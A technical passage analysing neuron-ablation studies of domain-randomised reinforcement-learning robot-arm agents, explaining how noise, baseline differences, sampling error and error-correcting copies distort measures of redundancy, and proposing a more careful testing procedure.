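| Fetch | yes | no | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.000 |
| Fetch | yes | yes | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.023 |
| Jaco | no | no | 0.995 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| Jaco | no | yes | 0.995 | 0.478 | 0.001 |
| Jaco | yes | no | 0.650 | 0.575 | 0.007 |
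| Jaco | yes | yes | 0.991 | 0.896 | 0.916 |

### Silencing one channel at a time

The hypothesis was that randomisation makes representations more redundant. If so, ablating any single channel should lower a randomised agent's score only slightly, and the score should vary less depending on which channel is ablated.

To test this, Dai and colleagues took the best of the five agents in each setting and zeroed the output channels of its two convolutional layers one at a time. The targets all lay in a single plane, with 80 for Fetch and 125 for Jaco, so each target accounts for 1.25 percentage points of the Fetch score and 0.8 of the Jaco score. They ran each test once with clean images and once with noisy ones.

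Removing one channel hardly affected the Fetch agents, except in the agent with joint readings and no randomisation, where losing one first-layer channel raised the failure rate to 40% (32 of the 80 targets). Dai and colleagues think this channel was strongly, but not exclusively, involved in locating the target. The randomised agent with joint readings had no such channel. This difference fits the hypothesis, but it rests on one channel in one agent, and another of the five seeds might not have developed that channel. The other Fetch results can't test the hypothesis because removing a channel did so little damage that redundancy had little to prevent.

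For Jaco on clean images, several first-layer channels mattered, several second-layer channels mattered somewhat less, and randomisation gave no particular advantage. On noisy images, the randomised agents clearly did better after ablation, both across the whole range of channels and in the worst case.

### From "more redundant" to "more robust"

In the first version of the study, Dai and colleagues interpreted the noisy Jaco results as a sign of redundancy, and their abstract gave "more redundant, entangled representations" as the main outcome of randomisation. In the revised version, they replaced "redundant" with "robust" in the abstract and attributed the ablation results simply to the randomised agents starting from a higher score in noise.

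For the Jaco agents with joint readings, this explanation is convincing. With nothing ablated, the randomised agents scored 0.896 in noise and the others 0.478. If removing any one channel lowered either agent's score by 10 percentage points, the randomised agent would still score 0.796 and the other 0.378. The randomised agent would look far better on a plot of scores after ablation, even though ablating any channel would have the same effect on both agents.

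The explanation fits the Jaco agents without joint readings less well. The randomised agents averaged 0.575 in noise and the others 0.635, so a higher starting score can't explain any advantage the randomised agents had after ablation. However, these averages cover five agents and 250 targets, whereas the ablation test used one agent and half the targets. The best randomised agent may well have started ahead of the best agent trained with fixed visuals.

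To settle this, a researcher would have to subtract each ablated score from the intact score of the same agent on the same targets. Noise would still make these differences harder to compare, as it does for any network.

In discussing the clean images, the revision also mistakenly names Fetch as the robot with an agent that is weak before any ablation. It should be Jaco, whose randomised agents without joint readings reached only 0.650 of the targets, while no Fetch setting scored below 0.983. The note beneath the ablation plots in the first version correctly named Jaco. The 0.650 is the same in both versions, which suggests that Dai and colleagues analysed the same agents and reached the new conclusion by re-examining the results, not by training new agents. They published a peer-reviewed version in *Neurocomputing* in July 2022, with Tamara Gerbert as an additional author.

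### What the agents used their cameras for

Scores after ablation are also hard to compare because the agents used their convolutional layers for different purposes. When the Jaco robot was invisible, agents trained with domain randomisation and given joint readings still reached 91.6% of the targets. Agents trained with fixed visuals and given the same readings reached almost none. Dai and colleagues infer that the randomised agents relied almost entirely on the joint readings to locate the arm and used the camera only to find the target. The other agents either located the arm by sight or could not cope with the unfamiliar image.

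Randomisation could easily have this effect. The arm looked different at every step while the joint readings stayed accurate, so the readings were the better guide. An agent that learned to rely on them may have stopped using its view of the arm instead of keeping it as a backup. Removing channels that still responded to the arm would then do no harm, because the agent no longer used them. To show that an agent could use either source, a researcher would also have to withhold the joint readings and check that the arm still reached its targets.

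The Fetch agents did not make the same switch. Even with randomised training and joint readings, they reached only 2.3% of targets when the robot was invisible. Fetch takes up much of the camera image, so Dai and colleagues could not rule out that the agents failed because the whole scene looked so different without it.

Some channels may have done nothing. For each channel, Dai and colleagues started from a random image and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase the channel's activation. Several first-layer channels in the Jaco agents appeared to be "dead", meaning that this procedure found nothing they responded to. The randomised agent with joint readings had a noticeable number of them, but the randomised agent without joint readings was the exception, perhaps because it had to rely on vision alone. Like other unused units, dead channels can make an agent look redundant in a single-unit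 test.

The clean images were also less familiar to some agents than to others. Every agent reached nearly all its targets under the visuals it had trained with, but randomised agents without joint readings did worse under the simulator's plain standard visuals, especially for Jaco. To check whether the constant changes caused this drop, Dai and colleagues trained agents whose visuals changed only at the start of each attempt, but the gap remained. The "clean" ablation test therefore tested randomised agents without joint readings under unfamiliar conditions. Repeating it with randomised visuals would show how much each channel mattered under their training conditions.

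### Selective robustness

The randomised agents were more robust in most of the other tests, but not all. The table shows the scores of the intact Jaco agents with joint readings when Dai and colleagues changed one thing about the scene.

| Change to the scene | Fixed visuals in training | Randomised visuals in training |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sphere of another colour | 0.451 | 0.987 |
| Extra cube in the target's colour | 0.258 | 0.970 |
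| Reflective ground | 0.618 | 0.946 |
| Dimmer main light | 0.587 | 0.442 |
| Camera moved by 20 cm | 0.399 | 0.356 |

Dimmer light hurt the randomised agents with joint readings most, lowering their score by 55 percentage points from 0.991. Randomised agents without joint readings lost only 18 points, but they started at 0.650 and ended at 0.473, while the equivalent agents trained with fixed visuals ended at 0.874. Randomisation had never included extra objects or reflections, so its benefits extended beyond the variations used in training, though not to every change in the image. As with noise in the input, spare copies of the same visual features would probably not help much with any of these changes.

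### Changes in the filters

With domain randomisation, filters in the first convolutional layer had more spatial structure, such as stripes or edges. Filters in the second convolutional layer tended to have larger weights, measured by the sum of their absolute values.

Dai and colleagues measured structure by using a Fourier transform to break each filter down into regular wave patterns. They then calculated the entropy of the patterns' shares of the filter's total power. Training starts from random weights, which spread the power roughly evenly, so the entropy of a filter with M by N weights starts near its maximum of log₂(MN). The further the entropy ends up below that maximum, the more organised the filter is. For example, a 4 by 4 filter starts near 4 bits. If it turns into regular stripes, with all its power split equally between two patterns, its entropy falls to 1 bit. The measure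 misses small, sharply localised details because these also spread their power over many patterns.

Neither change is evidence of redundancy, and the larger weights complicate the ablation test. A channel with larger weights may have larger activations. Setting it to zero would then disturb the next layer more, unless that layer's weights are correspondingly smaller. A randomised agent could therefore have larger ablation effects even if its information were just as redundant. A size-matched control would help separate the effect of size from that of redundancy.

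Randomisation also changed which images most strongly activated each channel. In the Fetch agents trained with fixed visuals, many second-layer channels responded most to red, the colour of the target. In those trained with randomisation, the channels responded most to more structured patterns of red and blue. If anything, the red channels look more like copies of one another than the channels trained with randomisation do, though two channels can respond to the same colour and still carry different information about where it is.

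### Overlapping activity

Randomised agents responded more similarly to a scene whatever its appearance. To measure this, Dai and colleagues recorded each layer's activity under the different test conditions, such as noise or an extra object. They then reduced each pattern of activity to a point on a plane using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar patterns near each other. The closeness of two points at distance d is exp(−d²/T), where T sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. A point's entanglement score is

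ln(total closeness to all other points / total closeness to points from the same condition)

and the layer's score is the average over all points. The score is 0 if a point's only near neighbours come from its own condition. If points from four equally common conditions mix completely, it is about ln 4, or 1.39.

| Robot | Randomised visuals | Joint readings | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer | Fully connected layer | Recurrent layer |
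|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | no | no | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Fetch | yes | no | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Fetch | no | yes | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fetch | yes | yes | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Jaco | no | no | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Jaco | yes | no | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Jaco | no | yes | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Jaco | yes | yes | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 1.37 |

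The randomised agents have the higher score in all 16 comparisons. The difference is largest for Jaco with joint readings and small in the later layers for Jaco without them. In the recurrent layer, points from the same condition typically account for about half of the total closeness in agents trained with fixed visuals, and about a quarter in randomised agents. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that randomised agents largely ignore irrelevant visual differences instead of using a different strategy for each condition.

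A layer can have high entanglement without any redundancy. Suppose one unit tracks the target regardless of the background, and all the other units are constant. Activity from different conditions would overlap completely, but removing that one unit would remove all the layer's information about the target. Conversely, ten copies of a unit that responds to both the target and the background colour would be highly redundant, but their activity would still differ between conditions.

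For the Jaco agents with joint readings, activations under noise and altered lighting overlapped least with those under the normal condition, whether or not the agents had trained with randomisation. Noisy images therefore put these networks into an unusual state even before ablation, so a channel may matter more or less on noisy images than on clean ones.

### Reliance on memory

The study's account of memory also changed. In the first version, Dai and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its initial random weights and retested the agent. For nearly all agents, resetting the recurrent layer did little harm. They concluded that training its connections was largely unnecessary for these tasks, but cautioned that the agents might still be using information from earlier steps.

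In the revision, Dai and colleagues report that randomised agents rely more heavily on recurrent processing. Arulkumaran, the study's joint first author, gives the evidence in a doctoral thesis, *Sample efficiency, transfer learning and interpretability for deep reinforcement learning* (2020). Arulkumaran ablated the recurrent state, the information the layer carries between time steps. All the randomised agents appeared to combine information over time, whereas agents trained with fixed visuals could succeed without complex recurrent processing. Ablating the state can give a different result from resetting the layer's weights, because a layer with random weights still passes on traces of earlier images and ablating the state removes those traces.

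Memory might explain part of the randomised agents' advantage in noise. If the noise changes from one image to the next while the target stays still, an agent that combines several images can average some of the noise away. This relies on redundancy across images and does not require two units to hold the same information at the same time. Neither memory test measured how much this averaging helped in noise. Arulkumaran lists greater entanglement as a major finding on randomisation and reports the greater use of memory, but does not mention redundancy in the thesis's summary.

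### Evidence from other agents

*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that learned from images to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers showed an agent trained with domain randomisation the same situations against a pink and a green background, and compared the activity in its last hidden layer. The agent still represented the two backgrounds differently, even though the colour made no difference to the task.

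This is closer to the robot-arm results than it may seem, because randomisation did make the pole-balancing agent less sensitive to appearance. Its estimate of future reward had a standard deviation of 6.2 across the randomised visuals, compared with 10.1 for an agent trained without randomisation. A third agent, trained with an additional regularisation term, had a standard deviation of 3.7. So randomisation alone removed only part of the unwanted variation, and the robot-arm agents may likewise have kept some. These figures do not measure how many units held the information needed to balance the pole.

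*Understanding RL Vision* examines an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game with procedurally generated levels. It proposes that such agents become easier to interpret as their training environments become more diverse. The researchers also edited the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to certain hazards without otherwise changing its behaviour, and checked the edits by seeing which hazards then made it fail. If an agent fails at a hazard after such an edit, the rest of the network has not fully compensated for the loss. But the edits removed features that the researchers had already identified, so they don't test how much the agent depended on single units. The proposal about diversity also concerns how well people can understand features, not whether those features have backups.

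A brief literature search found no later study that compares the effects of unit ablation in policies trained with and without domain randomisation. Computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle, even for joint ablation. Dai and colleagues mention joint ablation as a check for redundancy, but one that can require too much computation for larger groups. A layer of 32 channels, for example, has 496 pairs. Testing every pair on Jaco's 125 targets, with at most 20 time steps each, would take at most 1.24 million steps, about 6% of the longest training run for a single agent.

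## Why noise distorts ablation measures

Dai and colleagues' robot-arm agents differed most clearly after ablation when the images were noisy, but noise affects ablation scores in ways that have little to do with how many copies a network holds. It lowers the baseline score used to measure an ablation's effect and makes every score less certain. It can also make a network depend on copies it doesn't need on clean images, or make it perform better without a unit. The calculations below use made-up numbers unless a source is cited.

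### Different starting levels

An agent that scores higher before ablation tends to score higher after it, as the randomised Jaco agents with joint readings did under noise. Comparing drops in score instead of final scores corrects for this, but it doesn't settle which agent is more robust, because there are other reasonable ways to express a loss.

Suppose one agent reaches 90% of its targets in noise, another reaches 48%, and removing any unit lowers either agent's success rate by 5 percentage points. The table compares their losses on five measures.

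| Measure | Agent at 0.90 | Agent at 0.48 | Agent that looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after ablation | 0.85 | 0.43 | the one at 0.90 |
| Absolute drop | 5 points | 5 points | neither |
| Drop as a share of the intact score | 5.6% | 10.4% | the one at 0.90 |
| Increase in failures as a share of intact failures | 50% | 9.6% | the one at 0.48 |
| Fall in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.46 | 0.20 | the one at 0.48 |

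Psychologists have the same difficulty when they compare groups that start at different levels. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that two influences can add up on one scale and interact on another. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* therefore advises caution with proportion-correct scores unless the lines on the plot cross. For ablation, the lines cross when the agent that started ahead ends up behind. That agent's loss is then larger on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The lines for the agents in the table don't cross, so which agent lost more depends on the scale.

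A model of how the score arises can justify choosing one scale over another. Suppose an agent reaches a target whenever its safety margin m exceeds a random standard normal disturbance. Its score is then Φ(m), the probability that the disturbance is below m. If removing a unit always lowers the margin by 0.5, the drop in score depends heavily on the margin before removal.

| Intact score | Score after the margin falls by 0.5 | Drop |
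|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.981 | 1.4 points |
| 0.90 | 0.783 | 11.7 points |
| 0.48 | 0.291 | 18.9 points |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.5 points |

In this model, noise that takes an agent from 0.995 to 0.48 makes its ablation effects more than 13 times as large, although each unit's contribution to the margin is unchanged. Someone might therefore call the agent redundant after testing it only on clean images, but fragile after testing it only on noisy ones.

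The small drop at 0.995 is an example of a ceiling effect. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, say this occurs when a test is so easy that a substantial proportion of test-takers get the maximum score. A ceiling also hides differences in spread. In a simulation, *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* replaced every score above 33 with 33, which lowered the average and distorted the variance considerably. An agent that reaches nearly every target, as all the Fetch agents did, will therefore show little spread across ablated units, whether its representation is redundant or its task is easy.

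Scores also have a floor, which may be above zero. In the first version of their study, Dai and colleagues judged that a Jaco agent that reached 15 of 250 targets with its arm invisible could have done so by chance, because the arm sweeps through the space where the targets are. Once an agent's score is near this floor, removing more units can't lower the score much.

### Sampling error

The score of an agent tested in noise is an estimate, because another set of noisy images would give a slightly different one. Its standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the score the agent would get over endlessly many trials. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for n independent trials that each succeed or fail:

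standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 125 trials, the number of targets in the Jaco ablation tests, the standard error is 0.045 for an agent that scores 0.48 and 0.027 for one that scores 0.90. If each agent had a layer of 32 units and none of them mattered, the 32 ablated scores would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points for the weaker agent and 2.7 for the stronger one. Anyone who takes a narrow spread as a sign of redundancy would conclude that the stronger agent's layer is more redundant.

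The worst case is even more misleading, because the lowest of 32 independent results falls about two standard errors below the average by chance alone (2.07 if the errors are normally distributed). Ablating the most "important" unit would appear to lower the weaker agent's score by 9 points, to 0.39, and the stronger agent's by between 5 and 6, to 0.84. In the revised version of their study, Dai and colleagues remark that variability under ablation seemed to occur mostly alongside low performance. Sampling error would produce that association even if no channel mattered, though it can't be the whole explanation if some channels mattered a lot.

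A researcher can estimate how much the units really differ by subtracting the variance expected of sampling error from the total variance in ablated scores. If the weaker agent's ablated scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, and sampling error alone would produce 4.5, the real differences between units have a standard deviation of about √(6² − 4.5²) = 4 points.

Each drop contains the error in the intact score as well as the error in the ablated score. If the trials are independent and the two scores are about equal, the standard error of a drop is √2 times that of a single score, which is 6.3 points at a score of 0.48 and 3.8 points at 0.90. All 32 drops use the same intact score, so if it happens to be 4 points too high, every unit looks 4 points more important than it is, and averaging over units doesn't remove this error.

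Choosing the best of several agents can make ablation seem more harmful than it is. If five agents all have a true score of 0.48 and a researcher picks the one that does best in 125 noisy trials, its measured score will be about 0.05 too high on average. When the researcher then ablates its units and tests it on new noise, the score falls by about 0.05 whichever unit is missing. Dai and colleagues ablated the best of five agents in each setting. They note that the best randomised Jaco agent without joint readings performed significantly better than the average for its setting, which may reflect a real difference between agents, good luck in the test, or both. Measuring the intact score again on new noise after choosing the agent avoids this error.

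### Fixed targets and shared noise

The formula above assumes that trials are independent draws. But Dai and colleagues used the same grid of targets for every test, and the agent always took its most probable action. If the arm also starts from the same position, repeating a test on clean images gives the same score, and any change after an ablation is an effect of that ablation on those targets.

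Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of test items and one from randomness in the response to each item. Wang (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. For the robot arm, the items are target positions, and the randomness within an item comes from the noise added to the images. Using the same grid of targets for two scores removes data noise from their comparison on that grid. But the grid is only a sample of the positions the arm might have to reach, so the comparison may still be a poor guide to other targets.

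In noisy tests with fixed targets, the remaining error depends on how the agent's chance of success varies across targets. If the agent has a 48% chance at every target, the standard error is 4.5 points, as before. But suppose it always reaches 50 of the 125 targets, never reaches 55, and reaches the other 20 half the time. Its average score is still 48%, but the standard error falls to 1.8 points because only the results for those 20 targets vary from test to test. The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on the standard error when the targets are fixed and the noise is independent.

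Using the same noise for the intact and ablated agents reduces the error of the difference further. If a unit has no effect on the agent's actions, the two runs are then identical, and the measured drop is exactly zero instead of zero give or take 6 points. This technique, called common random numbers, is old. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces it to a paper by Kahn and Marshall in 1953. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the gain for n pairs of runs with outcomes Y₁ and Y₀:

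variance with shared randomness = variance with independent runs − (2/n) × Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

If both outcomes have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, sharing the noise cuts the variance of their difference to a tenth. The standard error for the weaker agent falls from 6.3 points to 2.0. Sharing the noise doesn't help if the outcomes are uncorrelated, and it makes the comparison less precise if they are negatively correlated.

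Sharma tested this on a simulated economy with 100 households, comparing policies with and without a basic income under 22 shared random seeds. When the policies were trained to balance output and equality, the estimated change in the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, was −0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis paired the runs by seed, and from −0.097 to 0.018 when it treated the same runs as independent. Only the paired analysis ruled out the possibility that the basic income had no effect.

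For a robot, shared noise stays useful only while the two runs resemble each other. Once the ablated agent moves differently, its camera records a different scene, and the same noise may affect its choices differently. If the simulator draws its noise from one continuous stream of random numbers, an attempt that ends one step early also shifts the noise for every later target. Giving each target and time step its own seed prevents this shift.

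A single noise sample may be unrepresentative even if every ablation uses it. A unit may seem important because one speckle near one target happened to matter when that unit was removed. All 32 ablations would use the same speckle, so several units could seem important for the same chance reason.

### Copies that become necessary in noise

Better statistics would not remove the next distortion, because it is a real change in what the network needs. Suppose three units each report whether there is a lion, and the readout takes a majority vote. Satellite computers use the same arrangement to survive faults. In noise, each unit is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The vote is wrong when at least two units are wrong, which has probability

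3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

Now remove one unit and let a coin decide when the other two disagree. Both are wrong with probability e², and they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), in which case the coin picks the wrong answer half the time. The error rate is

e² + e(1 − e) = e

Two copies are therefore no better than one, since a disagreement reveals that there is an error but not which unit made it. The cost of losing one of three copies is the difference between the two error rates:

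e − (3e² − 2e³) = e(1 − e)(1 − 2e)

The table compares this effect with that of removing the only unit in a network without copies, which then performs at chance. It also gives the degrees of redundancy and vulnerability, r̄ and v̄, for the three units.

| Error rate e of each unit | Intact accuracy with three copies | Accuracy after losing one | Ablation effect | Ablation effect with only one copy | r̄ | v̄ |
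|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50 points | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 97.2% | 90% | 7.2 points | 40 points | 1.85 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 80% | 9.6 points | 30 points | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 78.4% | 70% | 8.4 points | 20 points | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points | – | – |

The network in every row has the same three units doing the same job. On clean images, two of them are spare. In moderate noise, all three units help correct errors through the vote, so removing one lowers accuracy, most of all when e is about 0.21. In extreme noise, the units carry no information, so removing one has no effect. An ablation effect of zero can therefore mean either that the copies are perfect or that they carry no information.

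Noise also makes the two kinds of network harder to tell apart. The effect in the network with three copies is 2e(1 − e) times the effect in the network with one, and this ratio rises from 0 on clean images towards one half as e approaches 0.5. Over the same range, r̄ and v̄ both approach 1, their value in the UNIQUE system.

Gutknecht and colleagues analysed a less obvious case, the Hamming (7,4) code, which engineers use to correct errors in transmitted data. It adds three check bits to a four-bit message. Each check bit records whether three of the message bits contain an odd number of 1s. If one of the seven bits flips during transmission, the receiver can work out which. Gutknecht and colleagues treated the seven received bits as units and one of the message bits as the answer, then calculated r̄ and v̄ exactly for different probabilities of a flip.

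Without noise, r̄ is 1, because the received copy of the message bit is the only received bit that carries information about it on its own. But v̄ is 0, because the receiver can reconstruct any lost bit from the others. Noise makes this reconstruction less reliable than reading the bit directly. If each bit flips 10% of the time, reading the message bit directly is wrong 10% of the time, while reconstructing it from one check bit and two other message bits is wrong 24.4% of the time, because a single flip among the three gives the wrong result. Every received bit now adds something that the others can't fully replace, so v̄ rises. Meanwhile, r̄ falls below 1, because part of the information comes only from combining bits.

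As noise increases, the checks fail faster than the direct copy, since each check depends on several bits, any of which may have flipped. r̄ rises back towards 1, while v̄ peaks and then falls to 1. r̄ starts rising before v̄ peaks, so over some range of noise both increase. Like the three voting units, the code ends up looking as though a single unit held the answer, although its construction has not changed.

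A network with redundant units may therefore show larger ablation effects on noisy images than on clean ones because it is using its redundancy. If domain randomisation had produced extra copies of units, single ablations could have caused larger drops in performance on noisy images than on clean ones.

All this requires that the copies make at least partly independent errors. Exact copies that receive the same noisy image make the same errors, so removing one does not change the vote at any noise level. In a real network, the channels' errors are probably partly independent, because the channels receive the same noisy image but weight its pixels differently.

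### Improvement after ablation

Dai and colleagues found that when an agent performed below its best, ablating a channel could raise its score above the intact agent's. This happened only under conditions the agents had not trained for, such as noise, and the researchers took it as a sign of overfitting to the training conditions.

Chance is the simplest explanation for scores that rise after ablation. If none of an agent's 32 units matters and each test uses fresh noise, about half of the ablated scores will be above the intact one. For an agent with a success rate of 0.48, tested on 125 independent trials per ablation, the highest ablated score will be around 0.57. Whatever their cause, gains can appear only in agents that score below the maximum.

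A unit can also make the readout less accurate by passing on noise. Suppose the feature z is +1 or −1 and the readout is the sign of the sum of two units. On clean images both units equal z, so the readout is always right. Noisy images add random variation to both units, with a standard deviation of 1 in unit 1 and 3 in unit 2, which is more sensitive to noise.

| Units working | Accuracy in noise |
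|---|---|
| Both | 73.6% |
| Unit 1 only | 84.1% |
| Unit 2 only | 63.1% |

Removing unit 2 raises accuracy by 10.5 points, even though that unit carries information about z and gives 63% accuracy by itself. The readout weights both units equally, which did not reduce accuracy on clean images. A readout trained with this noise would give unit 2 one ninth the weight of unit 1 and reach 85.4% accuracy with both units. Removing unit 2 would then lower accuracy by 1.3 points.

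This fits Gutknecht and colleagues' equation for log loss. The information lost in an ablation is never negative, so any improvement must come from the mismatch term. It also agrees with Dai and colleagues' conclusion about overfitting, because a readout trained in the test conditions would have learned to discount a noisy unit.

Lesions can improve a network's performance even without noise. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* found that some lesions did so in a network of 19 neurons whose connections stayed fixed throughout the experiment. The evolutionary process that produced the network had added a feedback loop to cancel an input that was too strong, rather than removing the input, and this left units that competed with each other. Animals show similar effects. According to *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, cats that had lost part of their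 visual attention after damage to the cortex regained it after a second lesion in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain. One proposed explanation is that the second lesion removed inhibition.

Effects like these can be large in language models too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated random sets of attention heads as a control in OLMoE 1B-7B, which scored 4.80% on a test with repeated sequences before ablation. Across eight random sets, the score ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%. The test sequences were the same each time, so the variation came from the choice of heads. A single random set could have suggested either slight damage or a threefold improvement. The paper recommends using at least five sets when an effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

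Further tests can separate these causes. If the gain is due to chance, it disappears on fresh noise samples. If it arises because the ablated unit was passing noise on, it is absent on clean images and grows, at least at first, as noise is added. If it comes from competition between units, it may remain on clean images, unless the score is already at its ceiling.

### A procedure for noisy tests

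A researcher who wants to compare the redundancy of two kinds of network in noise could proceed as follows.

1. Train several networks of each kind from different random seeds, and ablate all of them instead of only the best.
2. Choose several noise levels, including none, and draw many noise samples for each test item.
3. Test the intact network and every ablated version on the same items with the same noise samples.
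4. Subtract each ablated score from the same network's intact score, and report both the drops and the intact scores.
5. Measure the most and least damaging ablations again on new noise samples.
6. Ablate units jointly, up to groups large enough to remove every copy.

Repetition matters because sharing noise removes only part of the error. With 20 noise samples for each of 125 targets, the standard error is at most 1.0 percentage point for a score of 0.48 and 0.6 points for a score of 0.90, even before pairing. Repetition helps less if the researcher also wants to generalise to new items. In Miller's example, item difficulty varies evenly from impossible to certain. Two answers per item reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

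Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang gives the example of two language models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. An ablated network is usually much more similar to its intact version than two language models are to each other, so the gain may well be greater for ablation.

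Measuring the ablation effect at several noise levels is more informative than measuring it at one, because it shows how the effect changes. In the voting example, as noise increases, the effect starts at zero and rises if there are three copies, but starts high and falls if there is only one. Comparing two agents at noise levels that give them the same intact score also helps, because the agent with the larger drop then has the larger loss on every scale. However, the agents then face different amounts of noise, so this comparison should supplement the one at equal noise.

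Joint ablation needs particular care in noise. The table gives the drops for the three voting units.

| Error rate e | One removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points |
| 0.1 | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 47.2 points |
| 0.2 | 9.6 points | 9.6 points | 39.6 points |

When e is 0.1, removing two units does 7.2 points of damage, half the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who stopped at pairs might conclude that the units work in series, when they are copies. Removing all three does 47.2 points of damage, more than twice the sum of the three single effects, and the overlap is visible only in this result. Any size-matched control should use the same noise.

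For the robot-arm agents, ablating each channel of one 32-channel layer in turn and testing it on 125 targets, with 20 noise samples at each of four noise levels, would take at most 6.6 million time steps per agent. That is about a third of the longest training run.

The number of trained agents is the harder limit. Thirty-two channels in one agent all come from a single training run, so they are not 32 independent pieces of evidence about the training method. Barez and colleagues treat stability across random seeds as a separate standard for interpretability findings, and suggest measuring it as the average agreement between every pair of seeds. A channel in one seed has no fixed counterpart in another, so researchers using ablation have to compare summaries, such as each agent's mean or largest drop.

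*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends reporting intervals instead of only the result of a significance test, because an interval shows both the size of an effect and its uncertainty. Suppose there are five agents of each kind, and the mean drop has a standard deviation of 2 points among agents of the same kind. The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds then extends about 2.9 points either way, however many noise samples each agent receives. If randomisation changed the average ablation effect by only 1 or 2 points, five agents per setting would probably not be enough to detect the change.
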